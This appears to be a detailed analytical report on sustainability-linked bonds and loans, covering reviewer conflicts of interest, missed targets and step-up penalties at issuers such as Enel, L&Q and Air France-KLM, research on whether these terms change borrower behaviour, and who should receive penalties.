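A company can also find out privately how a reviewer is likely to judge its indicators and targets. Sustainalytics sells an assessment of them that only the issuer's staff may use. The issuer can extend it to a full second-party opinion within 12 months but doesn't have to. A company that gets a poor assessment might improve its targets or look for another reviewer, and investors wouldn't know which it had done.

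The JBS and Tesco opinions are weak evidence that payment by issuers lowers reviewers' standards. Both reviewers disclosed that the indicator left out scope 3, and both still found that the bonds matched ICMA's principles. They may have wanted to please a client, but the principles set no minimum level of ambition, so a reviewer with no financial interest might have reached the same conclusion. The low pass rate in the Climate Bonds Initiative's own assessment doesn't show whether payment lowers standards, because that assessment applied a stricter test. Comparing issuer-paid and investor-paid opinions on the same bonds would be more informative.

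Reviewers reply that they depend on their reputation, since an opinion is worth buying only if investors trust it. As safeguards, Sustainalytics also separates its commercial and research teams and doesn't tie analysts' pay directly to particular deals. Environmental Finance, a trade publication, named it the largest external reviewer in 2020, and a firm with that many clients has little reason to risk its reputation for one fee.

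This argument is stronger for verification than for opinions. If a verifier approves a false emissions figure, a later correction can expose the mistake, and an accounting firm may also have to answer to its professional body. A reviewer's judgment that a target is "ambitious" is much harder to prove wrong. Reputation also protects investors only if they read and act on the opinions, and demand for the JBS bonds was strong despite the criticisms in that opinion.

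The industry's rules on conflicts of interest are fairly mild. The *External Review Guidance* recommends that the reviewer be independent of whoever advised on the loan's design, with barriers between teams where relevant, and disclose anything that could compromise its independence. The borrower can still choose and pay the reviewer. ICMA's equivalent guidelines are also voluntary, and ICMA's *External Reviews* notes that leading reviewers helped to develop them. However, the EU has begun to supervise reviewers of bonds that use its own green label.

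The quality of targets seems to worry specialists more than the accuracy of results. *Reforming Sustainability-Linked Bonds by Strengthening Investor Trust* (de Mariz, Bosmans and colleagues, 2024) surveyed only 14 experts about what was holding the market back. A third mentioned how issuers set targets, and a quarter mentioned the choice of indicators. Both are matters for a second-party opinion, which is optional under the principles.

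### Can outsiders check a loan?

Most borrowers keep their loan results private, so outsiders usually can't check them. Borrowers can have good reasons for secrecy, since the figures may reveal business plans or, for an AI developer, dangerous capabilities.

Loans, the private part of the market, are also the larger part. Companies signed $463 billion of sustainability-linked loans in 2024 alone, according to the LMA, while the Climate Bonds Initiative counted $279 billion of sustainability-linked bonds over five years.

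Some borrowers do publish their verification reports. BDO, a British accountancy firm, has published a limited assurance report from another, Forvis Mazars (2026), on its loan targets for the year to July 2026. Forvis Mazars warns that it didn't prepare the report for the benefit of third parties or consider anyone's interests except BDO's. The public can read the report, but would probably struggle to hold Forvis Mazars responsible if its conclusion were wrong.

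Lenders have the information to challenge a borrower, but they may prefer to protect the relationship. The cost of a separate review can also be hard to justify for a small loan. This has become a problem for banks that sell bonds to fund portfolios of sustainability-linked loans. One option is an outside review of each loan, but Nicholas Pfaff of ICMA says in Eco-Business' *New ICMA guidance aims to bring integrity to opaque sustainability-linked loan market* that this might make sense only for a portfolio of fairly few, similar loans.

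## How often have targets been missed and penalties paid?

At least eleven issuers have missed targets on their sustainability-linked bonds since 2022, and a twelfth, Repsol, paid without conceding a miss. That is 3% of the 400 issuers that ABN AMRO counted by early 2025. Few bonds had reached their test dates before then, so the share of tested bonds that missed their targets is a more useful figure.

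Public Power Corporation, a Greek electricity company, missed its target for 2022, one of the first issuers to do so. GlobalCapital's *SLBs fiddly but fundamental* put the interest rate step-up at 50 basis points on a 775 million euro bond, or about 3.9 million euros a year. In 2023, PKN Orlen, a Polish oil refiner, paid small step-ups on two zloty bonds whose target was an ESG rating.

Only a handful of bonds had been tested when GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* argued that these results disproved the belief that targets were easy. That was too few to support the conclusion yet.

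### Enel's missed target

Enel, which had made the format popular, incurred the largest penalty so far. Ten of its bonds, worth 10.2 billion euros, required it to cut emissions from its power generation below 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Its emissions that year were 160 grams per kilowatt-hour, about 8% above the limit.

GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* (2024) attributes Enel's missed target to coal. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Italian and Spanish governments feared energy shortages and made power companies run their coal plants longer and harder than planned. Enel maintained that it would otherwise have met the target.

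Enel's target was stricter than the 246 grams that the Science Based Targets initiative would have required that year, which is better evidence of ambition than the miss itself. Analysts at the ratings firm Sustainable Fitch took the miss as proof that the target had been ambitious, but a company can also miss an easy target when a government orders it to burn coal. The sale of its Russian business helped Enel cut its emissions intensity by 30% in 2023, though the fossil-fuel plants it sold may well keep running under their new owner.

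The 25 basis point step-up costs Enel about 25 million euros a year, and up to 96 million in total if all ten bonds run to maturity. Enel had forecast about 80 million the year before, according to S&P Global. It paid without a dispute, although according to GlobalCapital's *Sustainability-linked debt proponents can't have it both ways*, it might have been able to avoid paying, since the miss wasn't its fault. Enel disclosed the miss in a 500-page sustainability report, issued no separate statement and declined interviews.

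Bond prices barely moved when the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute warned that Enel would probably miss its target, a year before the miss was official. After Enel confirmed it, the affected bonds gained an average of 0.59% relative to unaffected ones, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. The maximum penalty, 96 million euros in extra interest, is about 0.94% of the debt, so investors had priced in perhaps a third of it before the confirmation, although the miss was by then very likely.

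Some investors welcomed the payment. Erik Bennike of the pension fund PensionDanmark called missed targets "a proof of concept", but warned that companies might stop trying if their targets turned out to be unrealistic.

Enel recovered quickly. *Why Europe Can Reignite the Market* (2025), from the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a research group, reports that Enel burned 78% less coal in 2024 and that its emissions intensity fell to 101 grams, well below its target. This doesn't cancel the step-up on the ten bonds. Enel has kept selling sustainability-linked bonds and has tightened its 2030 target from 125 grams to 72, but its 2027 target is 115 grams, which it had already beaten by 2024.

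New issues fell by 49% in 2024 and by another 35% in the first half of 2025, according to IEEFA, although Sustainable Fitch had suggested that Enel's payment could be a turning point for investor confidence. The market had been shrinking since 2021, so Enel's miss can't be the main cause, but it may have contributed. GlobalCapital expected a large penalty for something outside the issuer's control to alarm corporate treasurers.

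### From L&Q to Ampol

In 2024 the British housing association L&Q missed a target to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 20% from their 2020 level. Its emissions rose, partly because it temporarily stopped buying renewable electricity when energy prices soared. L&Q met its other two targets, for energy efficiency and affordable homes, but it had to meet all three to avoid a penalty. The coupon on 300 million pounds of debt rose from 2% to 2.125%, according to Bloomberg's *L&Q Incurs Penalty on $400 Million of Bonds as ESG Target Missed* (2024). The increase adds 375,000 pounds a year to L&Q's interest costs.

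A2A, an Italian utility, had 2.6 gigawatts of renewable capacity when its bond required 3. The strategy it published in early 2024 already implied a shortfall. The higher rate applies from the first interest period after A2A publishes its results. The auditor's statement was dated 31 March 2025, and the annual coupon date is 16 March, so the higher rate would not start until March 2026 (Net Zero Investor's *A2A misses SLB target, triggers 25bps coupon step-up*). Had A2A published about two weeks earlier, investors would have started earning the higher rate a year sooner.

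The car rental company Europcar also had to pay a step-up, according to GlobalCapital's *Rigour is route for SLB market to survive huge wave* (2025). Bloomberg Tax reports that Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment, also missed a target.

Axpo, the Swiss power producer, missed both of its targets for new renewable capacity. It blamed slow permits, a shortage of skilled workers and geopolitical tension. The step-ups on its three bonds are 15, 20 and 34 basis points, according to Net Zero Investor. Axpo hasn't disclosed their cost, which IPE (2025) puts at around 3.84 million Swiss francs.

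Air France-KLM was one of three more companies that reported misses within about a week in early 2026. It had promised to cut its jet fuel emissions per tonne carried one kilometre by 10% between 2019 and 2025, and blamed the miss on late aircraft deliveries, engine problems and longer flights around conflict zones. It had linked 1 billion euros of bonds to the target, half maturing in May 2026 and half in 2028. Business Travel News Europe reports that the 2026 bonds carried a redemption premium of 750 euros each, while the 2028 bonds pay an extra 37.5 basis points for two years. Barclays put the total cost at 7.5 million euros, which works out at 3.75 million for each half.

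The hotel company Accor missed two emissions targets on a 700 million euro bond, and each miss added 12.5 basis points. It mainly blamed growth in countries with more carbon-intensive energy, including China and India. Its emissions per square metre of hotel fell by about 15% between 2019 and 2024, according to GuruFocus, so it might have done better against an intensity target.

Ampol, an Australian fuel company, reported refinery emissions 3.5% above target after a series of operational problems. It will therefore pay 101% of the sum borrowed when it redeems its bond in 2028.

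Some companies have met their targets. Tesco beat its 60% emissions reduction target with a 68% cut, and confirmed in July 2026 in *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition* that its coupon would not change. Companies that meet their targets seldom make the news, so a list of known results will overstate the share of misses.

| Issuer | Target | Result | Penalty | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
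| Public Power Corporation | Target for 2022 | Missed | 50 basis points on €775 million | €3.9 million |
| PKN Orlen | ESG rating | Missed | Small step-ups on two bonds | – |
| Enel | Below 148 g per kWh in 2023 | 160 g | 25 basis points on €10.2 billion | €25 million |
| L&Q | 20% emissions cut from 2020 | Missed | 12.5 basis points on £300 million | £375,000 |
| A2A | 3 GW of renewable capacity | 2.6 GW | 25 basis points | €250,000 per €100 million of debt |
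| Europcar | – | Missed | Step-up | – |
| Axpo | 1,500 MW by September 2024, 2,300 MW by September 2025 | Missed both | 15 to 34 basis points on three bonds | About CHF 3.84 million, period unclear |
| Accor | Two emissions cuts by 2025 | Missed both | 25 basis points on €700 million | €1.75 million |
| Air France-KLM | 10% cut in emissions intensity by 2025 | Missed | 0.75% premium on €500 million; 37.5 basis points on €500 million | €3.75 million once; €1.9 million for two years |
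| Ampol | Refinery emissions in 2025 | 3.5% above target | 1% premium on repayment | One payment in 2028 |
| Repsol | 12% cut in carbon intensity by 2025 | 16.3% (11.0% by the old method) | 25 basis points on €650 million, paid voluntarily | €1.6 million |
| Tesco | 60% emissions cut by 2025–26 | 68% | None | None |

### What share of tested bonds have missed?

The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute analysed 17 bonds in 2024 and found that four (24%) had missed their targets, according to Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition*. About 24 bonds had deadlines that year, so the institute may have covered most of them. But the sample is so small that, if it were drawn at random from a larger market, the market's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%.

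Many more bonds were tested in 2025, when nearly 250 had target dates. Companies have been reporting the results during 2026, but nobody seems to have published a full count. The broadest statement comes from Grover Burthey of the bond investor PIMCO, who told Sustainable Investor that most bonds with a 2025 test date "remain on track". Burthey didn't give a percentage or say how many bonds PIMCO monitors, and a bond described as on track may still have missed its target. At most, the statement suggests that fewer than half missed.

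The publicly known cases set a lower limit. Two bonds from Air France-KLM and one each from Accor, Ampol and Repsol make five, and Axpo may add up to three more. Even eight would be only about 3% of 250.

The number of known misses is far below what past performance would predict. Feldhütter and colleagues estimated a 39% chance of missing if companies kept improving at their old pace, and 14% if they doubled it. On 250 bonds, those rates would produce about 98 and 35 misses. Either companies did much better than their records suggested, or dozens of misses attracted little attention. The second explanation seems at least partly right, since the known cases are mostly large European companies. A reasonable guess for the overall rate is roughly one in five, but the evidence also fits one in ten or two in five.

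Progress reports look worse than the final results. In an earlier draft of their study, Long and colleagues collected 531 yearly reports that made clear whether the issuer was on track, and in 58% of them, the issuer was not. In late 2023, the Climate Bonds Initiative found that the most common result among the 50 largest issuers was to be behind schedule on every indicator. It compared each company's average yearly improvement with the rate it needed, so a company that had cut emissions by 3% a year when its target required 5% counted as behind schedule.

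A company can be off track by this measure and still meet its target. Emissions often fall in steps, for example when a power company closes a coal plant, so a company that is behind in year three may catch up in year five. The 58% is therefore probably too high as a forecast of misses. It also counts some bonds more than once because they appear in several years.

The miss rate also depends on whether one counts bonds or companies. Enel's single shortfall counted as a miss on ten bonds, whereas L&Q's led to one penalty on £300 million of debt. A company with many bonds tied to the same target can therefore dominate a year's figures. Counting companies makes more sense for measuring how often borrowers miss their targets, but investors with a portfolio of bonds will care more about the bonds and the money at stake.

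### Are penalties really rare?

GlobalCapital observed that only a handful of companies had ever paid a step-up. Penalties are still rare across the whole market. The twelve issuers had at least 25 affected bonds between them, about 3% of the 823 that ABN AMRO counted.

Until 2025, penalties were rare mainly because few bonds had reached their test dates. About ten times as many deadlines fell in 2025 as in 2024, so that explanation is now weaker. If the full 2025 results include only the eight or so known cases, penalties will be rare among tested bonds too, and easy targets will be the most likely reason.

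Easy targets explain some of the successes. The Climate Bonds Initiative found that few outstanding bonds were past their test date by late 2023, and most of those had met their targets. None of the bonds that had met all their targets passed the Initiative's alignment test, though some had no emissions target. Emissions targets were also more likely to be off track than other kinds. Enel's case suggests that the war in Ukraine may have contributed to this, so the difference may not be due only to how ambitious the targets were.

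Issuers may repay some bonds before their targets are tested. De Witte's *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?* (2026) notes that issuers can call some of them before the target date. No known count exists of how many have done so to avoid a penalty, though higher interest rates made early repayment unattractive for bonds sold in 2021.

Poor reporting could hide more misses. Nearly all of the largest issuers publish their results, but Long and colleagues found that the issuers of 419 bonds, about half of their sample, had missed a reporting deadline at least once. They assumed that reports were due four months after the financial year ended, so some may not have been late under the bond contracts. They also found no sign that companies behind on their targets were more likely to leave out a report, though it is difficult to know how a company is performing when it publishes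 nothing. San Miguel Industrias, a Peruvian packaging company with a 380 million dollar bond, had reported so little by 2023 that the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute could only give it an even chance of missing.

A count of step-ups also leaves out other kinds of penalty. The law firm CMS found that almost half of the bonds it studied had a step-up. Almost a quarter required a payment to a third party such as a charity, over a fifth had a premium for investors, and more than a tenth required the issuer to buy carbon credits. If a company misses its target and gives money to a charity, the penalty doesn't appear in the bond's interest rate.

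### What about loans?

Nobody can calculate a miss rate for loans from public information, even though loans probably have many more tests than bonds. Byrne's *Sustainable Lending Weathers Market Slowdown* reports 486 new sustainability-linked loans in 2025, 42% fewer than in 2024, which implies more than 1,300 over the two years. If each has one test a year, these loans alone produce over five times as many yearly results as the bond market did in 2025.

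Companies that miss a bond target may also pay more on their loans. Enel said in 2023 that missing its target would raise the cost of its sustainability-linked loans and credit lines, but by considerably less than it would raise the cost of its bonds. L&Q had sustainability targets in most of its secured loans and credit lines, though it isn't clear whether those targets included the emissions target it missed.

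Accor offers a rare chance to compare a loan and a bond at the same company. The margin on its credit line rises by 0.83 basis points if it misses its targets and falls by the same amount if it meets them. That would change its interest bill by 8,300 euros a year for every 100 million euros borrowed. Business Travel News Europe reports that Accor hadn't drawn on the line and described its margin as "stable" at the end of 2025, the year it missed both targets on its bond.

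## Do borrowers improve more because of these terms?

Companies that already plan to improve have the most reason to sign a contract that rewards improvement, so good results after signing don't show that the contract caused them. Researchers call this problem selection. Suppose a power company decides in 2020 to close a coal plant in 2023. In 2021 it sells a bond with an emissions target that the closure will meet. Its emissions then fall and it avoids the penalty, but it would have closed the plant without the bond.

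Even *In defence of SLBs*, which GlobalCapital wrote to support sustainability-linked bonds, argues that the chief executive and the board have normally set the targets already, and that investors shouldn't think of the bond as a way to make the company greener.

There are other reasons to sign besides a wish for the reward or an existing plan. A company may want to prove a commitment it already has, which economists call signalling, or it may just want the label. These explanations predict different results:

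| Why the borrower signs | Before signing | After signing |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: the price changes its decisions | Need not be better than its peers | Improves faster than it otherwise would have |
| Selection: it already plans to improve | Has a plan that outsiders may not see | Improves as planned |
| Signalling: it wants to prove its commitment | Better than its peers | Stays better |
| Greenwashing: it wants the label | Looks better than its peers | Stalls or falls back |

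The hardest explanations to tell apart are incentive, where the terms cause a company to improve, and selection, where companies that would have improved anyway choose these terms. Companies improve after signing in both cases. Researchers can't observe what a company would have done without the contract, so they have to estimate it from other companies.

### Did bond issuers cut emissions faster?

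*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence on the bonds. They started with 336 bonds sold between December 2018 and February 2022, and traced them to 100 listed companies. They measured each company's emissions intensity as its scope 1 and 2 emissions divided by its sales, and compared the issuers with listed companies that sold no such bond or had not yet sold one.

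After selling a bond, issuers reduced their intensity six to seven percentage points a year faster than the comparison companies. The average reduction was about 6% a year, so the issuers roughly doubled the usual pace. Over three years, a 6% annual cut would reduce intensity by 17%, while a 13% annual cut would reduce it by 34%.

Berrada and colleagues controlled for size, profitability, debt and market value, and in some tests compared each company with its own past. They found no sign that issuers had been improving faster before they sold the bonds. The gap opened in the year after the sale. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of selection, in which companies that are already improving quickly sell bonds and keep improving. It doesn't rule out cases like the coal plant, because a closure planned before the sale would also show up as a sudden improvement afterwards. To rule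 those out, the researchers would have needed comparison companies with similar plans.

More seriously, the effect mostly disappears when measured in total emissions rather than emissions divided by revenue (intensity). After the sale, issuers' average intensity fell by 13% a year, against 5% for other companies, but their total emissions fell by 3% a year, against 2%. With controls, the difference in total emissions was one to three percentage points and was statistically distinguishable from zero in only one test.

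Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from higher sales. Producing more without emitting more would be real progress, but energy and raw materials became much more expensive in 2021 and 2022, and utilities and basic materials companies sold more than a third of the bonds. A power company that raises its prices by 20% but produces and emits as much as before reduces its emissions per unit of revenue by 17%. The study adjusted for differences between years and between industries, but not for booms in particular industries in particular years, so some of the decarbonisation it found could be the result of price rises.

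### Can theory separate incentive from signalling?

Berrada and colleagues also built a model of the company's decision. A manager can spend an amount *f* on a project that raises the chance of meeting the target from *p₀* to *p₁*. Missing the target costs the company a penalty *G* at the end of the period, and the interest rate is *R*. The manager goes ahead if

G(p₁ − p₀)/(1 + R) > f

A company will take on a project because of the bond only if the expected saving on the penalty exceeds the project's cost, net of any other savings. The cleaner equipment in the earlier example saved an expected 750,000 euros in penalties before discounting, so its net cost would have to be lower than that. Investors who care about the environment may pay more for the bond, but this doesn't change the condition.

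Selling the bond is a convincing signal of commitment only if the company bears some of the project's cost. Suppose the project costs 2 million euros. If investors pay 3 million more for the bond because of the expected environmental benefit, the company makes a profit of 1 million. Any company would want to sell such a bond, so investors can't infer commitment from the sale. If investors pay only 1 million more, the company loses 1 million, so it will sell the bond only if it values the environmental improvement or its reputation for it. The expected net cost of the clause is near zero for most issuers, which makes it hard for real bonds to be convincing signals.

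However, the model assumes that the manager would make no effort without the bond, so it doesn't cover a company that already intended to close a coal plant. Berrada and colleagues conclude from the faster fall in intensity that the penalty is probably large enough to motivate the average issuer, but this follows only if the bond caused the fall.

A more informative test would be whether companies facing larger penalties improved more. The study compared issuers by region, profitability and number of bonds, but not by size of penalty. It found weak evidence that companies with more than one bond improved faster. That could be because they had more money at stake, or because companies that kept issuing these bonds were more committed.

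### Did loan borrowers improve?

Selection is easier to see in loans. Du and colleagues found that borrowers were already safer than their peers before they signed. Loumioti and Serafeim (2022), in *The Issuance and Design of Sustainability-linked Loans*, found that the loans went mostly to companies with low environmental and social risk, so those with the most to improve were less likely to get one. Riskier companies that did get a loan were more likely to be judged on a broad rating than on a specific measure such as carbon emissions, which made their test vaguer.

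Three studies compared borrowers' environmental and social performance with that of similar companies that had no such loan: Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2025), *ESG Lending*; Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023), *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?*; and the 2023 draft by Du and colleagues. None found that borrowers consistently improved after signing.

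| Study | Borrowers tested | Main measure | Change after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 451, with loans from 2016 to 2021 | LSEG ratings and emissions | No consistent change if the loan's indicator was public; decline if it was not |
| Du and colleagues, 2023 draft | 293, with loans from 2017 to 2021 | Ratings from three firms | No improvement |
| Auzepy and colleagues | 187, with loans from 2017 to 2022 | MSCI ratings | No significant change |

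The decline in the first row comes from Kim and colleagues, who searched loan databases, press coverage and company reports for information on 1,831 loans. For 37% of the loans, they found no public information about a measurable indicator that affected the interest rate. The borrowers on those loans had better ratings than other companies before they signed. Afterwards, their ratings fell by 2.5 to 3 points on a 100-point scale relative to other companies, which was about 30% of their lead. In a stricter comparison with matched companies, the fall was 1.8 points, and the borrowers' direct emissions per dollar of revenue rose.

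The tendency of unusually high ratings to slip back towards the average can't easily explain this result, because borrowers with public indicators also started with high ratings, and theirs held up. Kim and colleagues conclude that these borrowers were certifying a commitment they already had, while those that kept their indicators secret were greenwashing.

The companies' borrowing costs support the view that they weren't after the discount. Including fees, the loans cost 8 to 13 basis points more than comparable ordinary loans when the indicator was public, and 16 to 18 more when it was secret. Even the smallest of these extra costs exceeds the average maximum discount, which was 4.87 basis points in the 2023 draft by Du and colleagues.

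If signing one of these loans were a convincing signal to investors, a company's share price should rise when it announces the loan. Kim and colleagues found that share prices reacted better to loans with public indicators than to loans with undisclosed ones. But Auzepy and colleagues found that share prices barely reacted for EU borrowers and fell by an average of 0.49% for American ones.

In their 2023 draft, Du and colleagues also found that borrowers had more bad news after signing in the categories that matched their contracts' indicators. But this test compared borrowers only with their own past, so closer press attention could explain the increase.

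Dursun-de Neef and colleagues did find that European companies' ratings improved after they took out sustainable loans, but the sample included green loans, whose money must go to particular projects.

Ratings are also an imprecise measure of a loan's effect. LSEG's ratings are percentile ranks, so a company with an unchanged rating may have improved as fast as its competitors. A borrower could halve its workplace injuries to meet a loan target and barely change its overall rating. Many of the loans were also weakly designed. Auzepy and colleagues scored the design of 364 of them, and the average was 3.47 out of 6. Only 40% clearly included a penalty. The studies show that the typical loan did little, but they don't show that a well-designed one would fail.

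### Why might bonds work better than loans?

The bond and loan results may differ partly because the studies used different measures. In the bond study, issuers' emissions intensity fell faster each year, but its level did not change significantly when Berrada and colleagues compared companies with their own past. Kim and colleagues also tested the level of intensity and found no change among borrowers with public indicators. The bonds and the loans with public indicators therefore look much the same on the most similar measure.

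There is still reason to expect a difference, because loans are less public, so missing a target is less embarrassing. Even among the loans that Kim and colleagues classed as transparent, only 15% had a publicly disclosed penalty.

The loan adjustment can apply every year, so it can add up to as much as the bond penalty, even though the bond penalty looks much larger. On a fully drawn loan of 500 million euros with a ratchet of five basis points in either direction, a borrower that fails its targets pays 500,000 euros a year more than one that meets them. Over five years that comes to 2.5 million euros, the same as the maximum penalty on the example bond.

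But many borrowers draw little of their loans. More than half of the loans in *ESG Lending* were revolving credit lines. Before signing, the secretive borrowers had drawn an average of 9% of their credit lines, compared with 23% at similar companies, and this changed little afterwards. With 9% of the example loan drawn, the difference between passing and failing shrinks to 45,000 euros a year, unless the contract also adjusts the fee on undrawn money.

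Banks also know their borrowers better than bondholders do. In the 2026 study by Du and colleagues, the average borrower had first borrowed from the same bank nine years earlier. PRI, an investor network, points out that banks specialise in monitoring borrowers, which should make it easier for them to enforce a target. But a long relationship also makes it easy to relabel an existing credit line as sustainability-linked.

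There is weak evidence that the terms matter to some borrowers. Companies whose ratings improved were less likely to renegotiate loans with a public indicator, perhaps because they were content with their discounts. Kim and colleagues found no such pattern in loans without a public indicator.

### Could reporting matter more than price?

The yearly reports and outside checks that come with a sustainability-linked bond could change behaviour even if the penalty were zero. Managers who must report a number each spring may watch it more closely, and a bad result gives investors a reason to ask questions long before the test date. GlobalCapital considers the step-up a token payment and thinks the bond is useful mostly because it gets investors and companies talking about the targets.

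The timing of the bond results is consistent with this. Issuers' emissions intensity began to fall faster in the year after issue, when reporting starts, but the higher coupon could not apply until 4.6 years after issue, on average. However, a company that took the penalty seriously would also start early, because cutting emissions takes time.

The loan results are some indirect evidence that reporting, if it helps, probably has to be public. Under the loan principles, borrowers with secret indicators are still supposed to report to their banks every year, yet their ratings fell. Borrowers with public indicators mostly held steady instead of improving, so publicity may do more to prevent backsliding than to speed up progress.

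But companies choose whether to disclose their indicators, and one that expects bad results has good reason not to. The difference between open and secretive borrowers may therefore be another selection effect. *ESG Lending* also classed a loan as transparent if the public could find out which indicator it used, whether or not the borrower later published its results.

External reviews are less common than the principles suggest. Auzepy and colleagues found an explicit yearly external review for only 48% of the loans they scored. According to Du and colleagues, Carrizosa and Ghosh studied reporting and audit requirements in American loans and found real progress under some contract designs and superficial compliance under others.

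A fairer test of the interest penalty would compare two groups of companies that all publish a dated target and an independently checked result every year, where only one group pays more interest for missing the target. If both groups improved equally, the penalty would have no effect beyond that of the reporting, and a company could get the same benefit without changing its debt.

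## Who should receive the penalty?

Investors usually receive the penalty on a sustainability-linked bond, so they earn more when the issuer misses its target. A fund that holds 10 million euros of the example bond gets an extra 25,000 euros a year for two years if the company misses. In an extreme case, Enel missed a target in 2024, and some holders received interest only because of the miss. The coupons on the affected euro bonds had ranged from zero to 0.5%, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. IPE reports that many responsible investors have avoided sustainability-linked bonds because they don't want to profit from a company's failure.

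Bondholders can do little to cause a miss, since they don't elect directors or decide which power plants to close. They are more likely to do nothing to prevent one. A fund that expects 50,000 euros from a miss has no financial reason to spend staff time pressing the company to avoid it. But the payment does give the fund a reason to check the reported result and insist on being paid. If the penalty went to someone else, investors would have less reason to do either.

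Some investors can't profit even from a miss, because they paid too much for the bond. Berrada and colleagues calculated two theoretical prices for each bond, a lower one (L) that assumes the company will certainly meet its target and an upper one (U) that assumes it will certainly miss. They then measured where the issue price (P) fell between the two:

(P − L)/(U − L)

Without discounting, L is 100 and U is 100.50 for the example bond, because the step-up pays 0.25 a year for two years. An investor who pays 100.25 scores 0.5 and breaks even on average if the issuer has a 50% chance of missing its target. One who pays 100.60 scores 1.2 and loses money whether or not the issuer misses, though the environmental benefit may be worth the difference to them.

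The issue price was above the upper limit for 36% of the bonds. These overpriced bonds then lost about 0.5% in the first 20 days of trading, while issuers' share prices tended to rise when an overpriced bond was large relative to the company. In effect, the buyers had transferred money to the shareholders. Feldhütter and colleagues found that later trading prices were within the limits, which is compatible with this result because most of the overpricing had disappeared after 20 days. An investor who buys after that has more to gain from a missed target than one who bought at issue.

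### How do investors profit from a miss?

Jo Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute told IPE that bond prices adjust to a miss in three stages. Before the test, investors can only guess whether the step-up will apply. When the company confirms a miss, the step-up becomes certain and the price should rise at once. But many investors rely on Bloomberg's data service, which takes time to show the new coupon, and the price can move again when it does. An investor who reads the company's report the day it comes out can buy before the others notice.

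Enel's bonds partly fit this account. The institute's 2023 analysis, cited in Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* (2023), suggested that prices already reflected the likely step-up. But that October, GlobalCapital's *Market ignores chance of step-up on €10bn of Enel SLBs* (2023) concluded that investors had overlooked it or given it little weight. The affected bonds were trading like Enel's other bonds, and sometimes more cheaply.

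After Enel confirmed the miss, yields on the affected bonds fell by 10 to 20 basis points relative to its other debt, according to MNI's *Enel (Baa1/BBB): SLB Step Event* (2024), a market news report. On a bond with four years left, 15 basis points is worth about 0.6% of the price, in line with the average gain of 0.59% mentioned earlier. A fund with 10 million euros of these bonds gained about 59,000 euros compared with one that held unaffected Enel bonds. Yields moved on the day of the announcement and the day after, and the bonds still looked slightly cheap afterwards. Richardson called the reaction "dramatic", while TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* described it as muted to marginally positive. The move was large for a coupon change that most people expected, though it had little effect on most portfolios.

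Ritchie (2026) reports in *Los bonos sostenibles premian ahora a quien anticipa incumplimientos* that Barclays sees opportunities for investors to profit from sustainability-linked debt by anticipating which companies will miss their targets.

These trading profits come from other investors, who sold the bond too cheaply, and don't increase the company's penalty. The trade could even be useful, because bond prices become a public forecast if enough people research which companies will miss their targets. Ulf Erlandsson, the institute's chief executive, wants more investors to approach these bonds like a hedge fund. GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* (2024) doubts that people who invest sustainably to do good will want to. It also warns that a trader who bets on a miss is betting against the company, and the company can influence the result.

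Larger penalties would make the trade more attractive. Bruno Caron, quoted by the law firm Miller Thomson, warns that if the step-up is too high, investors could buy a bond cheaply before an expected miss and sell it at a profit afterwards. That profit depends on the bond being underpriced before the miss, so his warning is not a strong argument against large penalties. Large penalties cause a more serious problem when a company asks bondholders to approve a fair change to its target, for example after a merger. With a step-up of 100 basis points for two years, investors who expect a miss would give up 2% of the bond's face value by agreeing.

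### Is the step-up a hedge?

Defenders of these bonds see the step-up as compensation for bondholders. A company that misses its climate target may be adapting too slowly, and could later face new regulations, lose customers or find investors unwilling to lend to it. Its bonds would then be riskier and worth less, and the higher coupon would make up some of the loss. Richardson calls this "just a hedge". On this view, holders of the company's ordinary bonds are worse off, because they face the same risk without the compensation.

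The usual penalty is about enough to cover a modest loss to investors. If investors demand an extra 25 basis points of yield on a bond with four years left, its price falls by about 1%. A 25 basis point step-up over those four years adds about 1% back. But the payment is fixed, so if yields rise by 100 basis points, it covers only a quarter of the loss. It also gives little protection against bankruptcy, when the company may be unable to pay any interest.

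GlobalCapital compares the step-up with an older clause. Some European companies rated one step above junk used to sell bonds whose coupon rose by 125 basis points if the company was downgraded. Investors knew a downgrade could cost them money, so they accepted a lower yield in return for this protection, and companies kept offering it.

There is much less evidence that investors fear missed sustainability targets. When Enel missed its target, its other bonds hardly moved, although their holders would receive no compensation. TwentyFour Asset Management thought the extra interest was too small to affect Enel's credit, and pointed out that the company's carbon intensity had still fallen by 56% in six years. After Public Power Corporation missed its target, the rating agency Fitch found no significant sell-off and no change in the bond's price, even though ESG-labelled funds held 60% of it.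 Euromoney reported that Fitch attributed this to investors not thinking the company had changed its strategy.

So the hedge argument is sound in principle, but in these two cases there was little visible loss to hedge. It may apply better to other borrowers. *The potential of sovereign sustainability-linked bonds in the drive for net-zero*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, warns that governments could face higher borrowing costs if they manage the move to a low-carbon economy badly.

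The argument also depends on who bears the cost of the failure. Suppose a power company generates 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year and misses its emissions target by 12 grams per kilowatt-hour, as Enel did. It then emits 1.2 million tonnes more than it promised. With a carbon price of 50 euros a tonne, those extra emissions cost it 60 million euros a year, and its bondholders have some reason to want compensation. Without a carbon price, the company pays nothing for the damage and may save money by not replacing its old plants. Missing the target could then make it a safer borrower, and the step-up would pay investors for an event that hadn't harmed them.

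De Witte makes the related argument that the value of a climate commitment depends on a carbon price, which no official label for these bonds can supply. Lenders to an AI developer could be in the same position. If a developer skipped a safety test and released its model sooner, it might earn more and be more likely to repay its debts, while people who had never lent it money would bear most of the danger. A step-up could still deter the developer, but it would be hard to justify paying it to the lenders as compensation.

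### What are the alternatives?

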